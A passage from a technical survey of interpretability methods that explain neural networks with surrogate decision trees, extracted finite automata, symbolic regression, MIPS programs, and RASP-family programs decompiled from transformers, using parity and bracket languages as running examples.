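M-of-n tests remove part of this difficulty because they count how many conditions hold. A single m-of-n test can check whether at least five of nine bits are ones, while an exact tree with single-bit tests needs 252 leaves.

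*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports the effect in networks. It replaced LIME's linear model with a small tree and measured local fidelity as the explained network grew deeper. The linear surrogates lost fidelity fastest. The trees levelled off or got worse once the network had more than two or three layers, which the paper attributes to axis-aligned splits. Trees with soft splits, which send an input partly down both branches, stayed closer to the network. But soft splits no longer give a rule that a person can follow to one leaf, so some of the gain in fidelity comes from giving up the readability that was the reason for choosing a tree.

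### Parity

Parity is much harder for trees to represent than a diagonal boundary. If the path to a leaf skips a bit, flipping that bit changes the parity but not the leaf, so the leaf is wrong for half of the strings that reach it. An exact tree must therefore test every bit on every path. It has one leaf for each input, just as a lookup table has one row for each input, so it needs 2ⁿ leaves for n bits, or 1,024 for ten bits.

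A smaller tree barely does better than chance. The best possible tree with 15 single-bit tests can single out eight of the 1,024 strings, and its fidelity is 50.4%.

When the output is the parity of the input bits, a greedy tree learner has no basis for choosing its first test. Whichever bit it tests, half the strings on each side have odd parity, so the split doesn't help predict the output. The same is true at every node until only one bit is left untested. On a finite sample, the learner chooses the top bit based on small chance imbalances in the data.

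Anchors fail in the same way. If *D* sets the free bits at random, even a rule that fixes nine of the ten bits has a precision of one half. The only anchor is therefore a rule that fixes all ten bits, which has a coverage of 1/1,024.

TREPAN's richer tests could in principle express parity compactly. Ten tests, "at least one of the ten bits", "at least two of the ten" and so on, determine the number of ones exactly, and they fit within the limit of 15 nodes. But TREPAN does not allow a feature to appear in two such tests on the same path, because generating inputs that satisfy both can be very hard. Decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can merge again, can also represent parity compactly. A diagram for ten-bit parity needs only 19 test nodes: one for the first bit and two for each later bit, one for when the count of ones so far is odd and one for when it is even.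 So the 1,024 leaves result from the tree form and don't show that parity is complicated.

### Comparing and querying trees

Despite these limits, trees are easy to reason about exactly. Two trees compute the same function if no input reaches leaves that predict different classes. An algorithm can check this by going through every pair of leaves with different predictions, one from each tree, and testing whether any input could reach both. Two trees with 16 leaves each have at most 256 pairs, and the time grows only polynomially with the size of the trees. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, comparing a tree with an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

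An auditor could use this to compare a network's surrogate trees from before and after retraining. The result would hold only for the surrogates, since two quite different networks can have the same 15-node tree.

A tree can also answer questions about inputs that are only partly known. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) writes each path of a tree as a set of linear inequalities, adds any constraints the user supplies, and uses a solver to find what remains possible. In the paper's example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature *T₁* plus the heat *T₂* added by a heater is between 0 and 100. A user who knows only that *T₁* is −10 learns that the water is liquid when *T₂* is between 10 and 110. Users can also ask for the nearest input with a different outcome, subject to conditions such as a fixed age.

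This tree tests the sum of two features, so its boundary is a straight diagonal rather than a staircase, but someone had to allow that sum as a test. State and colleagues also assume that a surrogate tree has high fidelity, because the solver's answers are exact for the tree but only as accurate for the network as the tree itself is.

### Recent comparisons

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve ways to replace an opaque model with a readable one. The opaque models were random forests of 500 decision trees each, not neural networks. Some methods fit a tree, a linear model or a set of rules to the forest's predictions, much as TREPAN does with a network. Others choose or construct one representative tree, or take rules from the paths of the forest's trees. The study covered 11 simulated settings, each repeated 100 times, and 67 public datasets.

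No method was best on every measure. A tree with a linear model in each leaf (SLIM) matched the forest's predictions best on 23 of the 28 regression datasets. A list of rules taken from the forest (inTrees) had the best average rank on the 39 classification datasets. Artificial representative trees, built to use variables as the forest does, were the most compact, with two to five tests in the simulated settings. An existing tree picked from the forest best reproduced the forest's use of variables on the public datasets, but one such tree in the simulations had 671 splits.

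In one simulation, the target was the parity of two bits, and the input included 18 irrelevant bits. RuleFit, which adds up weighted rules, matched the forest's predictions best but used the variables quite differently. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement in predictions is not enough to explain a forest. This should also hold for networks, though the rankings of the methods may not. A network contains no trees to pick from, so only the methods that fit a model to predictions can be applied to it directly.

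Recent work on networks is smaller in scale. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracted logical rules from networks with one hidden layer of 32 to 128 units. The networks were 95.1% to 96.3% accurate and the rules 92.6% to 94%, while a decision tree trained on the data reached 84.4%. TREPAN's results followed the same pattern thirty years earlier, also on a small network.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates, not necessarily trees, for 32 clinical models by querying them. Neural networks were the hardest to match, with the lowest mean *R²* (0.923), contrary to the study's hypothesis that tree models would be hardest. When the language model also received the weights of two of the networks, the mean *R²* for those two rose only slightly, from 0.947 to 0.951. Access to the weights may matter little when a surrogate only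 has to match outputs.

Whether a rule names components of the network matters for claims about mechanism. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), on transformers that make predictions from tables, accepts a simple rule as a faithful surrogate only if it passes four tests. Three compare the rule's outputs and accuracy with the model's. In the fourth, the researchers disable everything except the components that the rule names and check that the rule still matches the model. The paper's rules are formulas for voting or for comparison with typical examples. An if-then tree built from queries names no components, so the fourth test can't be run on it.

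### Equally faithful trees with different stories

If a tree is allowed only one test, testing whether *x₁* > ½ or whether *x₂* > ½ gives 75% agreement over the square with the earlier network that has the diagonal boundary. A reader of the first tree would conclude that only *x₁* matters, and a reader of the second that only *x₂* does. Further queries to the network cannot show which tree is better, because the two features play identical roles in it.

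Trees trained on data show the same ambiguity at a larger scale. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) collects all the trees whose score, which combines error and size, is within a few per cent of the best. Its examples for a census dataset differ in their rules and number of leaves. Nothing suggests that training trees on a network's outputs instead of the labels would remove this ambiguity, though unlimited queries to the network would remove the differences that come from a small sample.

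Decision trees that look different can compute the same function. One may test *A* and then *B*, and another *B* and then *A*, so the feature at the top need not be the most important. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) rewrote near-optimal trees for four datasets in a standard logical form that ignores the order of tests, and found that a substantial number were duplicates. Reporting that form instead of a tree removes disagreements that come only from test order, but it doesn't reconcile the trees for *x₁* and *x₂*, which compute different functions.

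An explanation based on trees doesn't have to report a single tree. SIRUS, one of the methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues tested, grows many trees on the explained model's predictions and keeps only the rules that recur often. It also restricts the cut-off values so that near-identical rules count as the same. In the diagonal example, such a procedure would probably report both features. This approach works well when the explained model has short rules that hold over large regions. But Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that it may leave out rarer structure that also contributes to the predictions. For ten-bit parity it would have nothing to report, because any rule that leaves even one bit untested covers as many odd inputs as even ones.

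## Finite automata and symbolic programs

An exact decision tree for parity has to test every bit on every path. A finite automaton instead reads the string one symbol at a time and applies the same few rules at every position. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it finishes in one of them.

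Parity needs two states, "even" and "odd". The automaton starts in "even", switches state when it reads a 1, stays in the same state when it reads a 0, and accepts if it finishes in "odd". The decision diagram for ten-bit parity needed 19 nodes because it had separate nodes for each position, whereas these two states handle strings of any length.

A recurrent neural network similarly reads a sequence step by step, updating a vector of activations, the hidden state, by the rule *hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)*. A second function turns the hidden state into an output. But the hidden state consists of real numbers, so it can take infinitely many values. To explain such a network with a finite automaton, a researcher has to decide which hidden states count as the same state of the automaton.

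### Grouping hidden states

In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on strings that did or did not belong to a simple language (*Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*). They could extract the language's grammar from the network during and after training, without knowing it in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likens this early work to recent searches for circuits in language models.

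Omlin and Giles published a typical extraction method in 1996. It divides each dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals and treats each resulting cell as a state of the automaton. The first hidden state to land in a cell determines the automaton's transitions from that cell. Das and Mozer built a network that groups its hidden states while it trains. They explicitly stated the assumption behind such methods, that the task requires a finite set of states and that the network's hidden state is always one of these plus some noise.

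The method returns an automaton even if the assumption is false. Kolen (1993) warned in *Fool's Gold* that discrete measurements and sensitivity to initial conditions can produce illusory finite-state descriptions. For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number *h* between 0 and 1. Each step doubles *h* and drops the whole-number part, and the output is 1 when *h* is at least ½. Starting from 0.3, *h* goes to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and back to 0.6, so the outputs begin 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

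With two cells, the method returns a two-state automaton that alternates between 0 and 1 and gets the fourth output wrong. With four cells, it returns a three-state cycle that gets the sixth output wrong. The number of states in these automata comes from the grid. If *h* starts at an irrational number, the outputs never settle into a repeating pattern, so every finite automaton eventually gives a wrong output.

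The assumption seems to hold for some trained networks. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000. A network that only approximated the right states would probably drift from them over so many steps.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

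In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, instead of fixing a grid in advance. L\* learns an automaton from a teacher who answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton misclassifies.

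L\* keeps a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending, and fills it in with membership queries. Two beginnings with identical rows count as the same state. For parity, it first queries the empty string, 0 and 1. The answers are no, no and yes, so the string 1 must lead to a new state. L\* then queries 10 and 11. The answers are yes and no, which match the two rows it already has, so it proposes the two-state automaton after five membership queries.

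A network that computes parity for strings of up to twenty bits and rejects all longer ones would give the same five answers. Only the equivalence query can distinguish the two networks, and this query is probably intractable for a recurrent network. Weiss and colleagues approximate it by comparing the proposed automaton with a second, rough automaton that they build by grouping the network's hidden states. They start with a single group and explore both automata in parallel.

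Sometimes two strings lead to the same group of hidden states but to different states of the proposed automaton. L\* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits its table, so the automaton must accept one of the strings and reject the other when some ending is added to both. The algorithm runs the network on both strings with that ending. If the network's output differs from the automaton's on either, the algorithm has found a counterexample. Otherwise the network also distinguishes the two strings, so the algorithm splits the group.

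Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement with the network, and every state in the final automaton reflects a difference in how the network treats actual strings. Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement between the two automata doesn't guarantee that either matches the network. Their method uses the hidden states only to look for counterexamples, so the automaton it returns describes behaviour, and its states need not correspond to anything inside the network.

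The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a set of small benchmark languages, in under two seconds each. In a harder test on 54 randomly generated languages, with a limit of 30 seconds each, it recovered 36 exactly. A grid with two intervals per dimension often gave more than 60,000 states and was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds. These automata were often over 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but Weiss and colleagues suspect that each hidden state may have had its own grid cell, which would make the automaton little more than a lookup table.

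The search for counterexamples was useful even when the extraction produced no readable automaton. One network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted the invalid address "25.net". After 178 seconds, L\* produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

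### Nested brackets

Some simple languages have no finite automaton. One is the language of balanced brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, as in (()()). Suppose an automaton were in the same state after three opening brackets as after five. After three closing brackets, it would have to accept both strings or reject both, but only the first is balanced. The automaton therefore needs a different state for each depth of nesting, and the depth has no limit. To handle depths up to *D*, it needs *D* + 2 states: one for each depth from 0 to *D*, and one for strings that it must reject whatever follows.

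Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on balanced brackets nested up to 11 deep and mixed with letters. Each automaton that L\* proposed handled brackets up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The last automata to follow the pattern reached depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With counterexamples found by random sampling instead, the automata reached only depths 2 and 3.

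The final automaton handles only eight levels of nesting, but the extraction had a limit of 400 seconds, so the network's own limit could be different. The sequence of proposed automata is a better clue, because they kept growing in a regular way, whereas for parity L\* stops at two states. A person can guess from this growth that the network keeps track of depth, but no single finite automaton can express a rule for every depth. The guess would also not be quite right, because in one of the last counterexamples the network accepted a string with unbalanced brackets.

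### Equations from a graph network

A formula can express things that no small automaton can, such as the inverse-square law of gravity. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a dataset. It represents each candidate as an expression tree, with variables and constants at the leaves and operators such as + or × at the internal nodes. A genetic algorithm repeatedly changes parts of the trees, combines parts of different trees, and keeps the trees that score well on accuracy and simplicity. The number of possible trees grows exponentially with the number of variables and operators, so the search works only for small problems.

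Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used a neural network to break a large search for formulas into smaller ones. They simulated particles that attract or repel one another and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. One function in the network computes a message from each particle to every other particle. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second function turns the total into an acceleration. If there are a billion candidate formulas for each function, a joint search has to consider 10¹⁸ pairs. After training, the two functions can be fitted separately, with two billion candidates in all.

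A message had 100 components, far more than the two of a force in a plane. To keep the messages small, Cranmer and colleagues either limited them to as many components as the space had dimensions, or added an L1 penalty that pushes most components towards zero. They then took the components that varied most and scored how well the true forces could account for them, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Simulation in two dimensions | 100 components, no penalty | 2 components | 100 components, L1 penalty |
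|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1/*r* force | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1/*r*² force | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Charged particles | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

Without a constraint, the components that varied most were almost unrelated to the forces, although the forces may have been spread over the other 98 components. With the penalty, the messages matched the forces closely for three of the four simulations and failed for charged particles. The recognisable forces therefore partly result from how Cranmer and colleagues set up the training. They also used the same simulations to train a network that computes a single energy for the whole system, and from it they recovered formulas for potential energy instead of force.

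To choose among candidate formulas, they weighed accuracy against length. Each formula gets a complexity *c*, which depends on its operators, constants and variables. The chosen formula is the one with the largest value of

$$-\frac{\Delta \log(\text{error})}{\Delta c}$$

where Δ is the change from the next simpler candidate. Suppose formulas of complexity 5, 7 and 12 have errors of 0.40, 0.04 and 0.03. Going from 5 to 7 cuts the error tenfold and scores 1.15, while going from 7 to 12 scores only 0.06, so the formula of complexity 7 wins.

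This procedure recovered many, but not all, of the simulated laws. One recovered law was a force that is zero within a distance of 2 and grows with the square of the distance beyond it. The search could find the formula, IF(*r* > 2, …, 0), only because Cranmer and colleagues had included IF and > among the operators. Without them, the search would have had to approximate the jump with a smooth curve, and a reader would probably not have recognised a threshold.

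Parity depends on the operators in the same way. With a remainder operator, the parity of ten bits is simply (*x₁* + … + *x₁₀*) mod 2. With multiplication but no remainder, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-(1-2x_1)(1-2x_2)\cdots(1-2x_{10})\big)$$

which is correct but doesn't mention odd numbers. With only addition and multiplication by constants, no formula exists. The product is also hard for a genetic search to find because, as with decision trees, leaving out even one bit makes the prediction no better than chance.

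Cranmer and colleagues also applied their method to a problem whose answer nobody knew. They predicted how much excess matter surrounds each clump of dark matter in a simulation of the universe, using the clumps nearby. Their new formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

In a further test, they removed the 20% of clumps with the most excess matter before training. The method returned a formula of the same form as before. The network had a smaller error than the formula on the clumps it had trained on (0.063 compared with 0.081), but a larger error on the removed clumps (0.142 compared with 0.089).

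This is good for astronomy, but it makes the formula a worse explanation of the network. Given those two errors, the formula and the network must differ by at least 0.053 on average over the removed clumps. Cranmer and colleagues had also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data instead of the network's outputs. The formula is best understood as a hypothesis about dark matter that they found by using the network.

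### From a recurrent network to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) combines automata with symbolic regression. Its method, MIPS, trains a recurrent network on a task, extracts a finite-state machine from it and writes the machine out as a Python program.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes, mainly by choosing better coordinates for the hidden state, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Next, it converts the hidden states into discrete variables. For example, it treats four tight clusters as the four possible values of two bits, and points on a regular lattice as whole numbers. This turns the network into a table that gives the next values of these variables for each input, and MIPS uses symbolic regression to search for a short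 formula that reproduces the table.

For parity, the program keeps one bit, `a`, which starts at 0. For each input bit `b`, it replaces `a` with `a ^ b`, where `^` means "exclusive or", and outputs the result. This is the two-state automaton in a different notation. The loop applies the same rule at every position in the string, so the symbolic regression only has to find a rule for two bits instead of a product of ten factors.

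Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that their networks had learned, and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model. MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. Both solved 19 of the tasks, which left 19 that neither solved. Parity was one of the 13 that only MIPS solved.

The comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. In each of its three attempts, GPT-4 Turbo received one pair of ten-element lists, while MIPS used a network that had trained on thousands of examples at every step. Michaud and colleagues say that their benchmark can't show that MIPS outperforms any language model, since such models can write many programs that MIPS can't. They wanted to know whether MIPS could solve tasks that a language model missed, and at the time it could.

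MIPS depends heavily on turning the hidden states into discrete values, as its failures show. In the task of computing the difference between the absolute values of two numbers, noise put a few wrong entries into the table, so no exact formula fitted it. In tasks that required finding the most frequent number so far, the networks stored information in continuous variables, which MIPS cannot represent. MIPS also failed at addition modulo 4 through 8, even though it can use a remainder operator and found the program for modulo 3.

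Neither MIPS nor GPT-4 Turbo solved balanced brackets. A Python program could solve the task with a counter that goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one, and a flag that records whether the counter has ever gone below zero. Unlike a finite automaton, this program works at any nesting depth. The smallest successful network had a hidden state of one number, which suggests it was tracking something like depth. So the class of programs contains a short, correct solution that MIPS did not find.

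Some of the programs MIPS found are hard to read. One task multiplies pairs of bits and tracks the parity of the products, which is `a ^ (b and c)` in Python. MIPS returned four clauses joined by "or", because its search considers only that form unless all the bits play the same role. Another task adds up the last five numbers. When MIPS simplified the network first, it produced a program that stores the five numbers and adds them. Without the simplification, it produced a program that also does the task but mixes five variables with constants such as 480 and 483, so it doesn't explain the method.

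A program allows much stronger checks than a network. MIPS converted a network that adds binary numbers into a program that uses the method taught in school, with a variable for the carry. Michaud and colleagues then translated the program into Dafny, a language for writing proofs about programs, and proved that it adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly. The proof applies to the network only if the program matches it on all those inputs, and MIPS checks this match only on samples.

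### Why hidden states merge

MIPS and the early extraction methods depend on hidden states forming distinct groups. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) extracted an automaton at every stage of training to study how such groups arise. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units to compute the parity of all strings of up to ten bits. They gave each string its own state and merged two states only if the network had the same hidden vector for both, rather than dividing the hidden space into a grid.

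At first the automaton was small and its outputs were random. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training string, which amounts to a lookup table. Once the training error reached zero, states merged until the automaton was finite. At that moment the error fell for strings of all lengths at once, and the network then handled strings of up to 10,000 bits.

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by the continuity of the network. Suppose two strings have nearby hidden vectors and require the same outputs from then on, and the network already gets one of them right. Because nearby vectors give similar outputs, training can correct the other string by moving its vector towards the first. In their simplified model, the two merge only if they require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data and

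$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

Here *N* is the number of continuations, *m* is the length of the shorter string, *n* is the length of the shortest continuation, and *C* is a constant that depends on the network. At each step, the untrained network multiplies the distance between hidden vectors by *G*, which is below 1. Merging therefore requires enough data, long enough strings and small initial weights. In the experiments, all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output. With too little data or larger initial weights, the network learned the training strings perfectly but performed at chance on strings of 100 bits.

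The final automaton still had far more than two states, because many pairs of states that could have merged did not. A standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state parity automaton. The reduced automaton gives the right output for every string, but it doesn't show that the network has many hidden vectors for "even" and many for "odd". A researcher who took the two states literally would expect only two hidden vectors.

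Other recent work extends automata to new kinds of input and output. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract automata whose alphabet can be infinite, so the inputs can be vectors of real numbers instead of a fixed set of symbols. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) concerns automata that write an output string as they read their input.

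Transformers fit this class less well. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so its automaton can return to an earlier state, but a transformer has no such update. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a small transformer on subtraction with remainders, they found no clear merging in its hidden layer, although its attention weights did show a similar pattern. They also cite evidence that transformers fail to learn parity for strings of arbitrary length, which a two-state automaton can compute.

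## RASP programs for transformers

A transformer processes all positions at once, in a fixed number of layers. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier used L\* to extract automata, designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language with the same limits. A RASP program is a fixed list of operations, without loops or branches, and each operation acts on the whole sequence.

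### Three operations

A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. An element-wise operation applies the same function at every position separately, as an MLP does. The other two operations, "select" and "aggregate", together imitate an attention head. "Select" compares each position with every position it has access to and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as "the two tokens are equal". For each position, "aggregate" then averages a variable over the positions marked for it. In the language models this work studies, a position has access only to itself and earlier positions.

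This program checks whether most bits in a string are ones:

```
so_far   = select(all positions up to this one)
share    = aggregate(so_far, bit)
majority = element_wise(share > 1/2)
```

For the string 10110 it produces these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| share | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| majority | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value at the last position is the answer, and the same three lines work for strings of any length.

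A RASP program for parity needs no more lines than one for majority. Multiplying the share at position *i* by *i* gives the number of ones, here 3/5 × 5 = 3, and an element-wise function can take the remainder after division by 2. But transformers that learn majority on short strings tend to get longer strings right, while parity has long been hard for them. RASP doesn't capture this difference because it is too permissive. Yang and Chiang (2024) point out in *Counting Like Transformers* that it assumes an MLP can compute any computable function and attention can test any relation between two positions.

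Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a subset of RASP into the weights of a standard transformer. According to Yang and Chiang, the user has to fix a maximum string length and write the "select" conditions in a restricted form, and the network computes the element-wise functions only approximately. Because the program behind a Tracr network is known, several groups have used these networks to test methods for recovering programs from weights. But a compiled network shows only that some weights run the program, not that training would find them.

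### What the dialects leave out

Later versions of RASP restrict the language to what transformers can represent exactly or learn easily. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) introduced RASP-L, which strongly limits how a program may use positions. The paper does not fully formalise RASP-L's rules, so it is hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program.

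Yang and Chiang gave a complete definition of their dialect, C-RASP. Its variables are either true-or-false values or counts. A program can count the positions so far at which a condition holds, add and subtract counts, and compare them, but it can't multiply two counts or take a remainder. Every C-RASP program compiles exactly into a standard transformer, with no limit on the length of the input. Their program for balanced brackets amounts to this:

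```
opened    = number of "(" so far
closed    = number of ")" so far
violation = closed > opened
accept    = (number of violations so far = 0) and (opened = closed)
```

No finite automaton can do this for every nesting depth, but automata can recognize some languages that C-RASP can't. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no C-RASP program can compute parity, though a two-state automaton can. It proves the same for another simple language, the strings of *a*, *b* and *e* whose last letter other than *e* is *b*. Both results hold even if programs can also refer to nearby positions and to periodic ones, such as every third position.

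A program that counts only symbols cannot compute parity. If the string's length and last bit stay fixed while zeros are changed to ones one at a time, the result of each comparison changes at most once, because it only tests whether the number of ones is above or below some threshold. With *k* comparisons, the program's output therefore changes at most *k* times. Parity changes with every added one, so the program must fail on some string of *k* + 2 bits. The full proof for C-RASP is harder because its programs can also count how often an earlier comparison was true.

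### Short programs and longer inputs

A model generalises in length if it learns a task on short inputs and also gets longer ones right. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to do this when three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, and its method must be simple enough to write in RASP-L. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on longer inputs. They reasoned that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the data.

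One of Zhou and colleagues' tasks was to count from one given number to another. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on sequences of 100. They also got transformers to generalise on parity by changing the input format and having the model output intermediate steps, so that a RASP-L program could solve the task. They present the conjecture as a prediction about behaviour and don't claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

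Huang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each *n*, the learner sees the correct outputs for all inputs up to length *n*/2. It then picks the simplest transformer that fits them, or one very nearly as simple, using a measure of complexity that includes the number of layers and the size of the weights. If the task has a C-RASP program, then from some *n* onwards the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length *n*. The proof relies on the fact that a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm gives a wrong output at some length, so long enough training inputs rule them all out.

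They also trained real transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 simple languages and tested them on strings of up to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the rest. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP the standard formalism for such questions and describes it as highly predictive.

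The theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports a later proof that no algorithm can compute this length for C-RASP in general.

That result also implies that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of C-RASP programs, whether the two accept the same strings. If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to find every pair of programs up to a given size that are not equivalent. For each pair, we could then search for the shortest string that one program accepts and the other rejects. Training inputs up to the length of the longest of these strings would rule out every wrong program up to that size. The required length would then be computable, which contradicts the earlier result.

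No algorithm can always find the shortest equivalent program either, because it could then be used to check whether any two programs are equivalent. One would write a third program that accepts exactly the strings on which the two disagree, and see whether it shrinks to a program that accepts nothing. Decision trees and finite automata don't have this problem. For a version of C-RASP with finite precision, researchers have proved an exponential bound on the length of strings needed to tell two programs apart, so comparison is possible in principle.

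### Translating a trained transformer

None of this shows that a trained transformer runs a short program internally. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for such programs in the weights. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on single tasks and translated each one into a new RASP dialect, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP).

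D-RASP stays as close to the transformer as possible. "Select" gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and "aggregate" turns the scores into attention weights as a transformer does. Programs can use any matrices and element-wise functions. Every program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position's number, both written as one-hot vectors.

To see how the translation works, take the first layer. The residual stream at position *i* is the sum **E***tᵢ* + **P***pᵢ*, where *tᵢ* is the token vector, *pᵢ* is the position vector, and **E** and **P** are the network's embedding matrices. The attention score between positions *i* and *j* is

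$$(\mathbf{E}t_i+\mathbf{P}p_i)^\top \mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{K}\,(\mathbf{E}t_j+\mathbf{P}p_j)$$

where **Q** and **K** are the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each combination of token and position, and each term becomes a "select" operation. The matrix for the token–token term is **E**ᵀ**Q**ᵀ**KE**. It has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, so a person can read off how strongly one token attends to another. The dimensions of the residual stream, which usually have no clear meaning of their own, have dropped out. Each head also produces two new variables, an average of tokens and an average of positions, which the next layer can use in the same way.

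Before each attention block and MLP, layer normalisation divides the stream by its standard deviation, which depends on the whole vector, so the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing this division with a constant would change the outputs negligibly. They prove that if this linear layer-norm assumption holds exactly, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer.

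The program is usually far too long to read. In a transformer with four heads per layer, each head makes a new version of every existing variable, and the total then doubles when the method splits the MLP into parts with one input each. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. The number of lines grows even faster, from 56 for one layer to 16,201,616 for four, because every head needs a "select" for each pair of variables.

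These lengths depend only on the number of layers and heads, so a transformer with random weights that meets the assumption has an exact program as long as that of a transformer that has solved its task. The exact program therefore has the same weakness as the lookup table for parity, and a reader learns something from it only if most of it turns out to be unnecessary.

### Pruning and primitives

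Huang and colleagues find unnecessary parts by intervening on the network. They put an adjustable gate on every connection, and a closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. An optimiser then sets the gates to keep both the difference between the pruned and original outputs and the number of open gates small. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then the paths through what remains, and finally individual "select" operations.

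The matrices and functions left after pruning are still arbitrary, so the method tries to replace each one with a primitive from a small library. One primitive selects positions where the key equals the query, another selects the position just before the current one, and a third keeps only the largest entry of a vector. Where no primitive fits, the method tries to make the matrix sparse, with whole-number entries, and a person interprets the result from heat maps.

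In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of "select" operations, 30% of the matrices that produce output scores, and 19% of MLP functions, so people still had to interpret most of these parts themselves.

Huang and colleagues measure each program's match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training. They count decompilation as successful if some program reaches 90%, and they report the shortest one that does. The test inputs have lengths up to 150, although the networks trained only on lengths up to 50.

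They call a program that meets this threshold causally faithful, but match accuracy alone measures only fidelity. The evidence for faithfulness comes from how they obtained the program, because most of its matrices derive from the network's own weights and the pruning removed parts the network could do without. Refitting the constants, split MLPs and leftover matrices weakens this evidence somewhat. In two of the published programs, the final replacement by primitives also lowered match accuracy below the threshold, from 92% to 80% and from 94% to 86%.

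| Type of task | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The table counts tasks by their best-generalising network. The three algorithmic tasks without generalisation were parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols.

The programs of 56 and 16,201,616 lines belonged to two transformers that found the most frequent letter in a string. Both shrank to equivalent three-line programs. The short program averages the letters seen so far with equal weights, uses each letter's share as its score, and outputs the letter with the highest score. It extends the majority program above to 26 letters.

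### Copying a list

In another task, the transformer reads a list of distinct numbers and has to write it out again after a separator. Apart from the rules for special markers, the extracted program is:

```
before   = select(key position = query position - 1)
previous = aggregate(before, token)
match    = select(key previous = query token)
next     = aggregate(match, token)
output   = the token with the highest score in next
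```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the transformer has already copied the first two numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| previous | start marker | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

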